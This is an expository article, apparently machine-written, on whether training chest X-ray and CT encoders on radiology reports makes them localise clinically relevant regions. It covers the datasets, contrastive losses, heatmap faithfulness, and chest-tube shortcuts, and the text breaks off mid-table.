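# Learning from radiology reports: whether text supervision directs medical imaging models to clinically relevant regions

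## Radiology images, reports and what it means for a model to look in the right place

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images and write reports on what they see. Hospitals file each report with its scan, and AI researchers use these archives to train models on scans paired with their reports. This approach, called text supervision, replaces the labels or outlines around diseased tissue that someone would otherwise have to make by hand for every image.

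Learning from reports saves labour, and it might also improve what a model learns. A radiologist's sentence names a finding and often its location, so a model that learns to match sentences to scans might also learn to use the parts of the scan that a radiologist would use. If it does, it should cope better with new hospitals and new diseases, and a doctor could check an answer by looking at which part of the image it came from. This has to be tested, and an unsuitable measure can easily make it seem true when it isn't.

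### The scan and the report

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is made by passing X-rays through the body onto a detector. Air lets most of them through and appears dark, while bone absorbs many of them and appears white. The image is flat, so a rib, a blood vessel and a tumour at different depths can appear in the same spot. In *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) call the chest radiograph the most common imaging study in the world. Doctors use it to find heart and lung disease and to check that tubes and pacemakers are in the right place.

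A CT (computed tomography) scan also uses X-rays, but the source circles the patient and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sections, or slices, that form a three-dimensional volume. An abdominal CT can contain 300 slices, and *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a radiologist often needs 20 minutes to read such a scan.

Here is an invented report on a chest radiograph, of a fairly typical kind:

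> Indication: Left pneumothorax, chest tube placed two days ago.
> Comparison: Chest radiograph from yesterday.
> Findings: Left chest tube in unchanged position. Small left apical pneumothorax, decreased. Small right pleural effusion. No consolidation.
> Impression: Decreasing left pneumothorax.

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A chest tube, or drain, lets the air out. "Apical" means at the top of the lung. A pleural effusion is fluid in that same space, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia. The findings section of a report lists observations, and the impression summarizes and interprets them. Nearly all of the 187,711 reports in *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) have an impression, but only 47,328 have a separate findings section.

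Much of this text describes anatomical location. When Chambon and colleagues ran an automatic tagger over the findings sections, 47% of the items it tagged were anatomical terms, which might help direct a model to the relevant regions. Other parts of the report are harder to learn from. "No consolidation" mentions a finding that is absent from the image. "Decreased" describes a change from an earlier image, which the radiologist had on screen but the model usually lacks. And one report covers a whole examination, often with a frontal and a side view, so a sentence may describe something visible in only one of them.

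Reports also leave things out. The invented report does not mention the heart, ribs or spine, which together fill a good part of the picture. A reader will assume they are normal, and often that is right. *SemEnrich* (2026), which adds missing normal findings back into reports, lists normal heart size among the usual omissions. But reports sometimes omit real disease too. In CheXpert Plus, the labels taken from the reports mark pneumothorax as present for 8.7% of images, absent for 25.2% and uncertain for 1.4%. For the remaining 64.7%, the report does not mention it.

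*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared CheXpert reports with radiologists' fresh readings of the same images. The reports left out 16 of 142 (11.3%) pleural effusions, 21 of 55 (38.2%) cases of atelectasis (partial loss of lung volume) and 14 of 32 (43.8%) enlarged hearts. The last two percentages come from few cases, but such omissions are plausible. If an intensive care doctor orders an X-ray to check a tube, the radiologist writes about the tube and may not mention a mildly enlarged heart.

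A model that treats "not mentioned" as "absent" learns some falsehoods. Chambon and colleagues made that simplification when they tested software that turns reports into labels. The software's best F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1.0 perfect) was 0.93 against radiologists who had read only the reports, and 0.44 against radiologists who had read only the images. The same ambiguity can also affect how reports are checked. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) gives an example in which two AI checkers rejected a report sentence when they compared it with a checklist of findings, then accepted it after the researchers put the list in a fixed order and entered the unmentioned findings as absent.

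### Where the training pairs come from

Despite these gaps, reports have the advantage that radiologists already write them in routine care. As Blankemeier and colleagues point out, using them therefore adds no labelling cost. Five collections that pair images with reports recur throughout this research. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus each come from a single institution. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *ReXGradient-160K*, drew on 79 sites, partly because a model tested at one hospital may fail at another. For CT, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024) released CT-RATE in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, and Blankemeier and colleagues released the scans and reports behind Merlin.

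| Collection | Type of scan | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest radiograph | 377,110 images, 227,835 examinations | One Boston medical centre |
| CheXpert Plus | Chest radiograph | 223,228 images, 187,711 examinations | Stanford |
| ReXGradient-160K | Chest radiograph | 273,004 images, 160,000 examinations | Three US health systems |
| CT-RATE | Chest CT | 25,692 scans | One Istanbul hospital |
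| Merlin | Abdominal CT | 25,494 scans | Stanford |

Reports are more plentiful for radiographs than for CT scans. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses CT-RATE's roughly 26,000 scans, which have reports, alongside a lung-screening collection of about 72,000 chest CTs without reports. Merlin was trained on patients' diagnosis codes as well as their reports, so its supervision did not come from report text alone.

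### What the models compute

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The *CLEAR* chest X-ray encoder, which peterhan91 shares on Hugging Face, takes an image 448 pixels square and cuts it into patches 14 pixels square, making a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 patches. Its embedding has 768 numbers. Its training set combined the three radiograph collections in the table, for a total of 873,342 pairs.

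Many current image encoders are vision transformers. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) describes how these networks convert each image patch into a vector, add a code for the patch's position, and include one extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. Older encoders are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and record where each pattern appears.

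Text supervision produces two main kinds of model. A contrastive encoder is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to score a scan as more similar to its own report than to other patients' reports. It outputs similarity scores and cannot generate text. A generative vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, so it can answer questions or draft a report. Hamamci and colleagues built one of each on the same image encoder. CT-CLIP is contrastive, and CT-CHAT adds a language model and further training on more than 2.7 million questions and answers. Researchers call either kind a foundation model if its training data are large and broad enough to make it adaptable to many tasks.

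A contrastive encoder can detect a finding without having seen a labelled example of it, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds the image and two phrases, "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", and measures how similar the image is to each. A function called softmax then turns the two similarities into probabilities. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, the probability of an effusion without any rescaling is 1/(1 + e^(−0.10)), or about 0.52.

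An effusion probability close to 0.5 may still be a good score if images without an effusion reliably get a lower one, such as 0.49. AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, captures only this ranking. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfection. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six contrastive models and found that three gave probabilities bunched around 0.5, though two of those three still had acceptable AUROCs.

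Researchers can also freeze an encoder and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. If the probe succeeds, the embedding contains the information the probe was trained to predict, but the model may not use that information for anything else. Sourget and colleagues trained a linear probe that predicted patients' sex from the embeddings of the model MedImageInsight with an AUROC of 0.98. They noted that this alone does not show that the model relies on sex to detect disease.

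### How a heatmap is made

None of these outputs includes a location, so researchers compute a heatmap, a picture of the regions estimated to have contributed to the output. Three methods are common.

The method that takes the least computation is to read off attention weights. Inside a transformer, each patch's vector is repeatedly updated with a weighted mix of the other patches' vectors, and these weights can be displayed on the image grid, with larger weights shown brighter. But a weight measures how much a patch contributes to the mix at one step, and later steps may discard that contribution.

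Grad-CAM computes a heatmap from a network's score for a finding and the output of its last convolutional layer. That output is a stack of coarse maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. For each value in map *A*ₖ, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly, then averages the results over the map to get a weight *w*ₖ. The heatmap is the weighted sum *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …, with negative values set to zero, stretched to the size of the image. For a contrastive encoder, the score can be the similarity between the image and a phrase. The heatmap remains coarse after stretching. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers a seventh of the image's width.

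Masking methods hide parts of the image and measure how the model's output changes. The simplest version slides a square across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. LIME, a more elaborate version, divides the image into irregular segments, hides many different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to predict the score from which segments were visible.

These methods define importance differently, so they can disagree about the same image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, warns against resolving the disagreement by choosing the map that fits one's clinical intuition. That would be confirmation bias, and it would defeat the purpose of checking.

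### Four different claims

A model does not literally look at anything. People who say that one "looks in the right place" may mean any of these:

- The region in the heatmap overlaps the region a radiologist marked.
- Something inside the network tracks a term that radiologists use, such as "effusion".
- The explanation is plausible: an expert finds it convincing.
- The explanation is faithful: it shows what in the input actually determined the output.

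The contrast between plausible and faithful explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language models. Its argument applies to images with little change. Its most useful point is that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking radiologists to rate heatmaps therefore measures plausibility. Scoring heatmaps against radiologists' outlines also largely measures plausibility, because the outlines record where the model *should* have found its evidence.

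Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish that the explanations reflect how the model reached its answers either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer.

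Intervening on the input gives evidence about faithfulness. A heatmap implies that some parts of the input mattered more than others, so one can erase those parts and see if the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg have reservations about this test because it assumes that each part contributes independently of the rest. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

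Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, shows why the distinction matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on labels, without report text, that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist on the team reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest tube. The AUROC was 0.94 on cases with a tube and 0.77 on cases without one. The tube is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being the finding. It predicted the label well because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had one, but those patients were already being treated. The model performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the detection.

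Now suppose a model of this sort gets the image from the invented report. It gives a high score for pneumothorax because of the tube, but its heatmap highlights the top of the left lung. This can happen because the tube may run up to the same spot, and a coarse map cannot separate the two. The heatmap overlaps the radiologist's outline and would look plausible to most readers. A linear probe might even find a "pneumothorax" signal in the embedding, though that signal could reflect the tube. However, the heatmap is not faithful if we read it as evidence that the model detected air around the lung. A heatmap that highlighted only the tube would have looked wrong but been far more informative, because it would have shown what the model used. To expose the failure, one could digitally remove the tube and leave the lung unchanged, then keep the tube and remove the signs of pneumothorax. If the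 score collapses in the first case and holds in the second, the model was relying on the tube.

Training on reports does not obviously solve this problem. Sourget and colleagues compared pneumothorax patients with and without tubes, and five of their six contrastive models did better when a tube was present. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had performed at about chance on pneumothorax in their main test. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained linear probes on one of the same models and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with a tube and 0.812 without, but their tube labels were unreliable. Such gaps suggest that models rely on tubes but don't prove it, because patients with tubes may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. There is still reason to expect the problem, because a radiologist can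 correctly write "left chest tube" and "left apical pneumothorax" in the same report, and recognising the tube can help a model considerably in matching that report to its image.

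## How training on reports can tie words to image regions

A radiology report contains no coordinates, so although "small left apical pneumothorax" names a place, nothing in the training data connects the phrase to any pixels. In the simplest kind of training, the only feedback is whether a whole image and a piece of text belong together. An encoder can still learn to match "pneumothorax" to patches where the lung has collapsed, or to patches that show the chest tube. Both outcomes follow from the training objectives, which researchers have revised several times since 2020.

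### Whole images against whole reports

Contrastive training on radiology reports began with ConVIRT, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020). They trained its chest X-ray version on about 217,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR.

At each step ConVIRT takes a batch of *N* pairs and picks one sentence at random from each report. Its two encoders embed the images and sentences, and two small networks project the resulting vectors into a shared space. The similarity *s* of an image and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. The loss for image *i* is

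ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ]

where sᵢₖ is the similarity between image *i* and sentence *k*, and the sum runs over all *N* sentences in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own sentence. The temperature τ controls how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability.

In an example batch of three image-report pairs, one image has similarity 0.6 with its own report and 0.4 and 0.2 with the other two. Dividing these similarities by a temperature of 0.1 and exponentiating gives e⁶, e⁴ and e², or about 403, 55 and 7. The correct report gets a probability of 403/465, or 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.91.

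The temperature also determines which wrong reports matter most. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong report's similarity is that report's probability divided by τ. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope is 1.17 for the report with similarity 0.4 and 0.16 for the one with similarity 0.2, so training mostly pushes away the wrong report that most resembles the right one. At a temperature of 1, the slopes are much closer, at 0.33 and 0.27. Focusing on the closest wrong report helps if that report describes a subtly different disease, but does harm if it describes the same disease as the right report.

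ConVIRT also computes the loss in the other direction, picking the right image for each sentence, and takes a weighted average of the two.

ConVIRT randomly flips its training images left to right, which makes the words "left" and "right" much harder to learn. A flip moves a right-sided effusion to the other side of the image, while its sentence still contains the word "right". The encoder could in principle work out which side is the patient's right from the position of the heart, which normally lies mostly on the left.

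ConVIRT had a large influence outside medicine. OpenAI used a simplified version of it for CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CheXzero later applied CLIP's weights to chest X-rays.

### Words against regions

Disease usually fills only a small part of a medical image, so a single vector for the whole image can easily miss it. In *GLoRIA*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021) therefore kept the whole-image loss and added a local loss that compares individual words with individual image regions.

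GLoRIA takes its regions from an intermediate layer of a convolutional network, where each cell of the grid has its own vector vⱼ. The text encoder splits rare words into pieces, such as "Car", "dio", "mega" and "ly", and GLoRIA averages the pieces so that "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) has one vector tᵢ. The similarity of word *i* and region *j* is the dot product sᵢⱼ = tᵢ · vⱼ, which the method normalises and turns into attention weights:

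aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ₂) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ₂)

The weights for a word add up to 1 across the image. They define a region vector specific to that word, cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, in which the regions that match the word best count most. GLoRIA then measures the cosine similarity between each word and its own region vector, and combines the results for the whole report:

Z = τ₃ log Σᵢ exp(⟨cᵢ, tᵢ⟩/τ₃)

This works as a soft maximum, so a few well-matched words can give a report a high similarity score. The local loss is the same contrastive loss, with *Z* in place of the whole-image similarity, and is also computed in both directions.

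Suppose an image has four regions, and the word "effusion" has a similarity of 0.5 with the region that contains fluid and 0.1 with each of the others. At a temperature of 0.1, the fluid region gets 95% of the weight, compared with 25% in a plain average. Most of the training signal from the local loss therefore goes to the region that the encoder already scores highest, whether or not it is the right one. If "pneumothorax" matches the chest tube most closely early in training, the tube will get most of the signal.

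Attention weights always sum to one, so a word that matches nothing in the image still gets a full set of weights. If the four similarities fell to 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the weights would be the same, because only the differences matter. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2022) point out in *That's the Wrong Lung!* that many report sentences do not refer to any particular region, and they tried giving the model an extra vector to attend to when nothing in the image fits. They had found that GLoRIA's attention hardly changed when they swapped "left" and "right" in a sentence.

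### A text encoder for radiology

*BioViL* went back to a single loss on the whole image and focused on improving the text model. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier methods used language models poorly suited to radiology. ClinicalBERT, which both ConVIRT and GLoRIA used, breaks "pneumothorax" into five fragments. BioViL's new text encoder, CXR-BERT, keeps the word whole because its vocabulary is drawn from biomedical abstracts, clinical notes and radiology reports.

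CXR-BERT first learned to fill in hidden words in all three kinds of text. It then continued this training on chest X-ray reports alone, with an added contrastive task of matching each report's impression section to its findings section. For example, the impression might be "Decreasing left pneumothorax" and the findings "Small left apical pneumothorax, decreased". The task therefore teaches the encoder that differently worded passages can describe the same thing.

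BioViL introduces images only at this stage. Its joint loss is 0.5 times the two-way contrastive loss between image and impression, plus the hidden-word loss, which stops the language model from deteriorating. The joint training does not flip images. BioViL also projects each cell of the image grid into the shared space before averaging the cells into an image vector, whereas ConVIRT projects after averaging. This order affects whether the score can be tied to a location in the image.

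### Cross-attention in place of a fixed similarity

A cosine is a fixed formula, and Lai, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *CARZero*, suspected that it was too simple for reports that mix several findings and locations. CARZero lets the network learn the comparison. The sentence vector, multiplied by a learned matrix, becomes a query *Q*. The patch vectors, multiplied by two other learned matrices, become keys *K* and values *V*. The model then computes

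softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The keys decide how much weight each patch gets for this sentence, and the values decide what each patch contributes. A small network processes the result, and a linear layer reduces it to one number, the score for the pair. The model does the same with the whole image as the query and the words as keys and values, and trains both scores with contrastive losses.

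CARZero also uses a language model to add sentences of the form "There is [disease]" to the training reports, so that training and testing use the same phrasing. Changes in wording account for much of the improvement. On ChestXray14, a large public test set, a plain contrastive model's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.796 when the prompt changed from "There is [disease]" to "A disease of [disease]", without any retraining. Adding cross-attention raised the 0.796 only to 0.801. With the added sentences in training, cross-attention raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.810, and replacing the learned score with cosine similarity lowered the 0.810 by about 0.005. These small differences are weak support for the claim that cosine similarity is inadequate.

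The attention map became more useful for finding lesions. Its point of highest attention fell inside the radiologists' box 54% of the time on average across ten findings, compared with 37% for GLoRIA. The rate varied widely by finding, from 78% for effusions down to 46% for pneumothoraces and 18% for fractures.

*RadZero* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returns to cosine similarity but applies it patch by patch. A language model first splits each report into sentences with one finding each, 6.45 per examination on average. RadZero computes the cosine similarity between each sentence and every patch, uses a softmax over those similarities to weight the patches and combine them into one image vector, and compares that vector with the sentence again. At each training step, it treats every sentence from the image's own report as a correct match, whereas ConVIRT and CARZero draw one at random.

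RadZero's heatmap shows the patch similarities before the softmax, so a phrase that matches nothing can produce a map that is low everywhere. On the same ten findings, the map's hottest point fell inside the box 62% of the time. With images at CARZero's resolution of 224 pixels, it did so 54% of the time, the same as CARZero. The new way of comparing text and patches therefore did not improve localisation on its own, and the gain came with the higher-resolution images.

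### Predicting the missing words

Reports can also supervise an image encoder without any comparison between patients. *Advancing Radiograph Representation Learning with Masked Record Modeling* (Zhou, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes masked record modelling (MRM), which hides half of the word pieces in each report and 75% of the patches in its image, and trains a model to restore both.

The image encoder processes only the visible patches and averages their vectors. MRM adds this average to the vector of each visible word, and a small decoder predicts the hidden words from the result. The report loss is

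L_R = −Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | visible words, visible patches)

where the uᵢ are the hidden word pieces. A separate decoder restores the hidden patches at twice the input resolution, with the squared error as its loss L_I, and the total is L_R + L_I.

Language models of this type are usually trained with about 15% of the text hidden. Zhou and colleagues hid 50% to make the decoder depend more on the image. In "small right pleural effusion", a decoder given "pleural" can often predict "effusion" from the text alone, and then the image encoder learns little. "Right" is much harder to predict without the image, particularly if other clues in the report are also hidden.

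MRM's report loss helps, especially when few labels are available for fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues removed it and fine-tuned the encoder on 1% of the labels in a public chest X-ray collection, the AUROC dropped from 0.794 to 0.747. With all the labels, it dropped only from 0.859 to 0.851. They also tried passing on the maximum of the patch vectors instead of the average, which might be expected to favour small findings. This lowered the AUROC to 0.772 with 1% of the labels and made no difference with all of them.

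### How an encoder can learn location without boxes

GLoRIA, CARZero and RadZero compare text with individual image regions, so training can at least link words to locations. It is less obvious how BioViL could learn such links, since its loss uses only the average over the image.

Call the patch vectors p₁ to p_L and the phrase vector *t*. If the image vector is the average of the patch vectors, then its dot product with the phrase is

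v · t = (p₁·t + p₂·t + … + p_L·t) / L

The image's score is the average of its patches' scores. Cosine similarity also requires scaling the image vector to unit length, but this divides every patch's score by the same number, so their relative contributions don't change.

Training on reports can tie words to image regions even though the loss treats every patch alike. When the loss raises the score of a matched pair, it pushes every patch vector in that image in the same direction and by the same amount, whether the patch shows fluid or a collarbone. But the encoder applies the same weights to every patch of every patient, so it cannot move one patch vector in one image alone. A change that makes this patient's collarbone score higher with "effusion" does the same for other patients' collarbones, including those whose reports do not mention an effusion, so the correct image gains no advantage.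 Only image content that recurs with a phrase, and is mostly absent without it, can raise the scores of correct pairs relative to incorrect ones.

Consider two patients and four patches each:

| Patch | Patient A, "pleural effusion" | Patient B, no effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear upper lung | Clear upper lung |
| 2 | Clear upper lung | Clear upper lung |
| 3 | Heart | Heart |
| 4 | Lung base with fluid | Clear lung base |

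At the start, every patch scores 0.1 with the phrase "pleural effusion", so both images also score 0.1. The model therefore gives the phrase a 50% chance of belonging to patient A, and the loss is 0.69.

If the encoder's weights change so that the upper lung and heart patches score 0.5, both images rise to 0.4 and the loss stays at 0.69. If instead only the fluid patch rises to 0.5, patient A's image scores 0.2 and patient B's stays at 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the right match rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the clear lung base patch also drops to −0.3, the probability reaches 0.88. Patient A's patches now score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a heatmap of the effusion without anyone having drawn a box around it.

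The same reasoning applies to MRM, because its report decoder receives only the average of the visible patches. In the models with attention, each word can also give more weight to some patches in an image than to others, but these models still have to learn which content goes with which word by comparison across patients.

Experimental support for this argument is mixed. Boecking and colleagues compared patch scores inside and outside the boxes that radiologists had drawn for phrases in MS-CXR, a benchmark they built. Their measure, the contrast-to-noise ratio, is the gap between the average scores inside and outside a box, divided by the combined spread of the scores. BioViL reached 1.03 with its whole-image loss alone and 1.14 with GLoRIA's local loss added. So training on whole-image averages can produce some localisation, and explicitly comparing text with regions improves it.

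However, this measure takes the absolute value of the gap, so a map that is hot everywhere except in the box can also score well. In *ELVIS*, Seo, Shin and colleagues (2023) retrained ConVIRT and CLIP on chest X-ray reports. When they kept the sign of the gap, ConVIRT's ratio fell from 0.43 to −0.02 and CLIP's from 0.34 to −0.12. An image encoder and a text encoder that had never trained together scored 0.12. On this evidence, whole-image training on reports had taught the two models nothing about where findings are.

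The discrepancy may arise because the models project their vectors at different stages. ConVIRT averages the patch vectors and then applies a non-linear network, so its score is not a sum over patches, and an individual patch vector need not be meaningful in the shared space. BioViL projects each patch vector before averaging. Its highlighted areas also overlapped the boxes better than those of a simpler baseline, which would be unlikely if its maps were mostly inverted. The argument for localisation without boxes therefore depends on the architecture, and knowing that a model was trained on reports is not enough to determine whether the argument applies.

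Local losses do not guarantee a link between words and image regions either. LoVT, which compares regions with sentences, had a signed ratio of only 0.01 in the same test. Seo and colleagues noticed that lung patches that were similar in the image encoder were no longer similar after projection into the shared space. Their method adds a loss that preserves this similarity, and its signed ratio was 1.12.

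### Where the argument breaks down

The recurring content in the four-patch example need not be the disease. Suppose patient A has a pneumothorax, with the edge of the collapsed lung (the pleural line) in patch 4 and a chest tube in patch 3, and patient B has neither. Raising the score of either the tube or the pleural line to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.31. If the tube crosses three patches and the line only one, the same increase in the tube's score lowers the loss further, to 0.05, because it brings the score of patient A's image to 0.4.

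A model can learn to tell a pneumothorax from a chest tube only from patients who have one without the other. Some patients do, such as those whose tube is draining an effusion, but most pneumothoraces in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set came with a tube. Boecking and colleagues name this pairing as a limitation of their method. Splitting reports into single findings, as RadZero does, does not remove the problem, because the image paired with the sentence about the pneumothorax still shows the tube.

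Small findings are hard to learn even without a competing cue. In a grid of 1,024 patches, raising one patch's score by 0.4 raises the image's average by about 0.0004. A small finding has to produce a very strong response, or one that spreads over many patches, before it affects the loss much. BioViL did poorly on rib fractures and small pneumothoraces, which its developers attributed to image resolution. Averaging would also make these findings hard to learn, so resolution may be only part of the explanation.

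Another weakness is that the argument treats the vector for patch 4 as a description of what is in patch 4. A vision transformer repeatedly mixes the patches' vectors, so the vector at the heart's position may end up encoding the fluid at the lung base. The encoder could then give the heart patch a score of 0.5 and the fluid patch 0.1. The image's score and the loss would be the same, but the heatmap would highlight the heart. The sum over patches would still be correct, but it would no longer show which pixels mattered. Deep convolutional networks have a milder form of this problem because each cell draws on a wide area around it. RadZero passes its patches through two additional transformer layers before comparing them with text, so its similarity maps may have the same problem. Some CT methods reduce the ambiguity by matching each organ separately to the sentences about it.

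The argument also assumes that the reports mention the finding. If they never do, no phrase recurs with it, and training on the reports does little to make the encoder represent it. Bergström, Yue and Johansson (2025), in *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?*, tested this with age, which affects how a chest X-ray looks but which reports seldom mention. They trained small classifiers on the outputs of seven existing encoders. Two image-only encoders and MRM predicted age best. GLoRIA and a successor of BioViL did worse, although both had done well on diagnoses taken from reports. The encoders differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reports, but MRM's good result fits the explanation. MRM is trained to reconstruct the image as well as the report, which favors retaining information the radiologist left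 out.

Occasional omissions, like those Kobayashi and colleagues found, can be worse than consistent ones. An image may show an enlarged heart that its own report doesn't mention, while another patient's report in the same batch does mention one. Contrastive training treats that image and the other patient's report as a mismatch, so it lowers the enlarged heart's score for the phrase that correctly describes it.

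Accurate reports can cause the same error. In the batch of three, the wrong report with a similarity of 0.4 might come from another patient with the same small effusion, and at a temperature of 0.1 it gets most of the push away from the image. This is common with normal scans, because radiologists often use templates to report them. McInerney and colleagues found that 21.8% of training images in a dataset built on MIMIC-CXR had reports with no abnormal sentence. That would be about 56 images in a batch of 256. If all 56 reports had the same text, the model could do no better than a 1-in-56 guess at which report belonged to each image, and the loss for those images could not fall below log 56, or about 4.0. Real templates vary slightly, and a model can lower its loss by exploiting the variations. Boecking and colleagues warn that false mismatches can lead models to memorise irrelevant features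 of the text and image.

*MPDRL* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss to try to fix this. It estimates how similar two patients' diseases are, from 0 to 1, and adds the other patient's term, multiplied by that weight, to the top of the fraction. If the report at 0.4 has a weight of 1, the top becomes 403 + 55, the loss falls from 0.14 to 0.02, and the push against that report nearly disappears. The benefits so far are small. Together with several other changes, the method beat the best competitor by 0.2 percentage points of AUROC on one pneumonia test and trailed by 0.1 on CheXpert. The weights depend on disease labels that are taken from the reports and treat "not mentioned" as "absent", so if a radiologist leaves out an enlarged heart, training still pushes the image away from the correct phrase.

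## Training with and without reports: matched comparisons

An encoder trained with reports also learns a good deal from the images. To measure what the text adds, researchers would ideally train the same encoder twice on the same images, once with the reports and once without, and give both versions the same tests. Few have done exactly that, and most instead compare encoders released by different groups, which also differ in size, resolution and training images. *A survey of the impact of self-supervised pretraining for diagnostic tasks* (VanBerlo, Hoey and Wong, 2024) reviewed 124 studies of image-only self-supervision and found the chest X-ray studies difficult to compare directly because their training and testing procedures differed.

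### Early results in both directions

In 2021, the evidence favoured training with reports. *Joint Learning of Localized Representations from Medical Images and Reports* (Müller, Kaissis and colleagues, 2021) presented LoVT, a method designed for tasks that depend on location. LoVT divides each image into a 7-by-7 grid and each report into sentences, then uses attention to match sentences to regions. One of its losses contrasts each region with the others in the same image, which stops them from all getting the same vector.

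Müller and colleagues trained LoVT on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 18 detection and segmentation tasks (drawing boxes around findings, or outlining them pixel by pixel). It came first in 10 of them, against competitors that included both image-only and text-supervised methods. LoVT could do well on these tasks even though its heatmaps for phrases were hardly better than chance in Seo and colleagues' test, because detection and segmentation models get further training on boxes or outlines that people have drawn. The encoder only has to supply useful information about each region, and that information need not match any words.

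The results for RAD-DINO suggested the opposite. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argued that reports limit what an encoder learns, because "No cardiopulmonary process" can describe thousands of healthy chests that look different. To make RAD-DINO, they continued training DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on 838,000 chest X-rays without any text. In DINOv2's method, two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same image. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the whole image and for patches that only the teacher can see. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

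Pérez-García and colleagues froze RAD-DINO and several text-trained encoders and fitted linear probes to them. They scored the probes by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 100, and guessing scores the percentage of images that have the finding. On VinDr-CXR, a public collection that radiologists annotated, RAD-DINO averaged 52.8 over seven findings. MRM, which learns to restore both hidden words and hidden image patches, averaged 51.3. The contrastive encoders scored much lower. CheXzero averaged 40.0, and BioViL-T, a successor of BioViL, averaged 32.4.

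RAD-DINO's largest leads over the other encoders were on pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), where it scored 59.4 to MRM's 47.1, and tuberculosis, where it scored 66.3 to MRM's 59.3. Fewer than 1% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, MRM's only training source, mention either disease. MRM scored higher on enlarged hearts, 79.7 to 69.9, and on enlarged aortas, and reports describe both of these findings well. This pattern would be expected if text mainly helps with what radiologists write about. However, RAD-DINO had also trained on more than twice as many images, from more hospitals. When Pérez-García and colleagues cut its training set to about the size of MRM's, the two encoders performed equally well.

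Müller and colleagues could not have compared LoVT with DINOv2, which was not released until 2023. Part of the reversal happened because image-only training improved.

### When the report contains the answer

Bergström and colleagues suspected that the benefit of reports depends on the task, and drew diagrams of how the image, report and label affect one another. In every diagram, the patient's condition affects the image, and a radiologist reads the image and writes the report. For a diagnosis, the report largely determines the label, or entirely if software extracts the label from the report. For a prognosis, such as whether the patient will return to hospital within a year, the label depends mostly on how the disease progresses and on outside circumstances. The image and report affect it only weakly, by informing treatment. Overlapping circles beside each diagram show how much information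 the image, report and label share.

They measured this overlap by training one classifier on the reports alone and others on the images alone, using seven released encoders. The table gives results with roughly 1,700 to 3,200 training examples:

| What the classifier predicts | AUROC from the report | AUROC from the image | Best image encoder |
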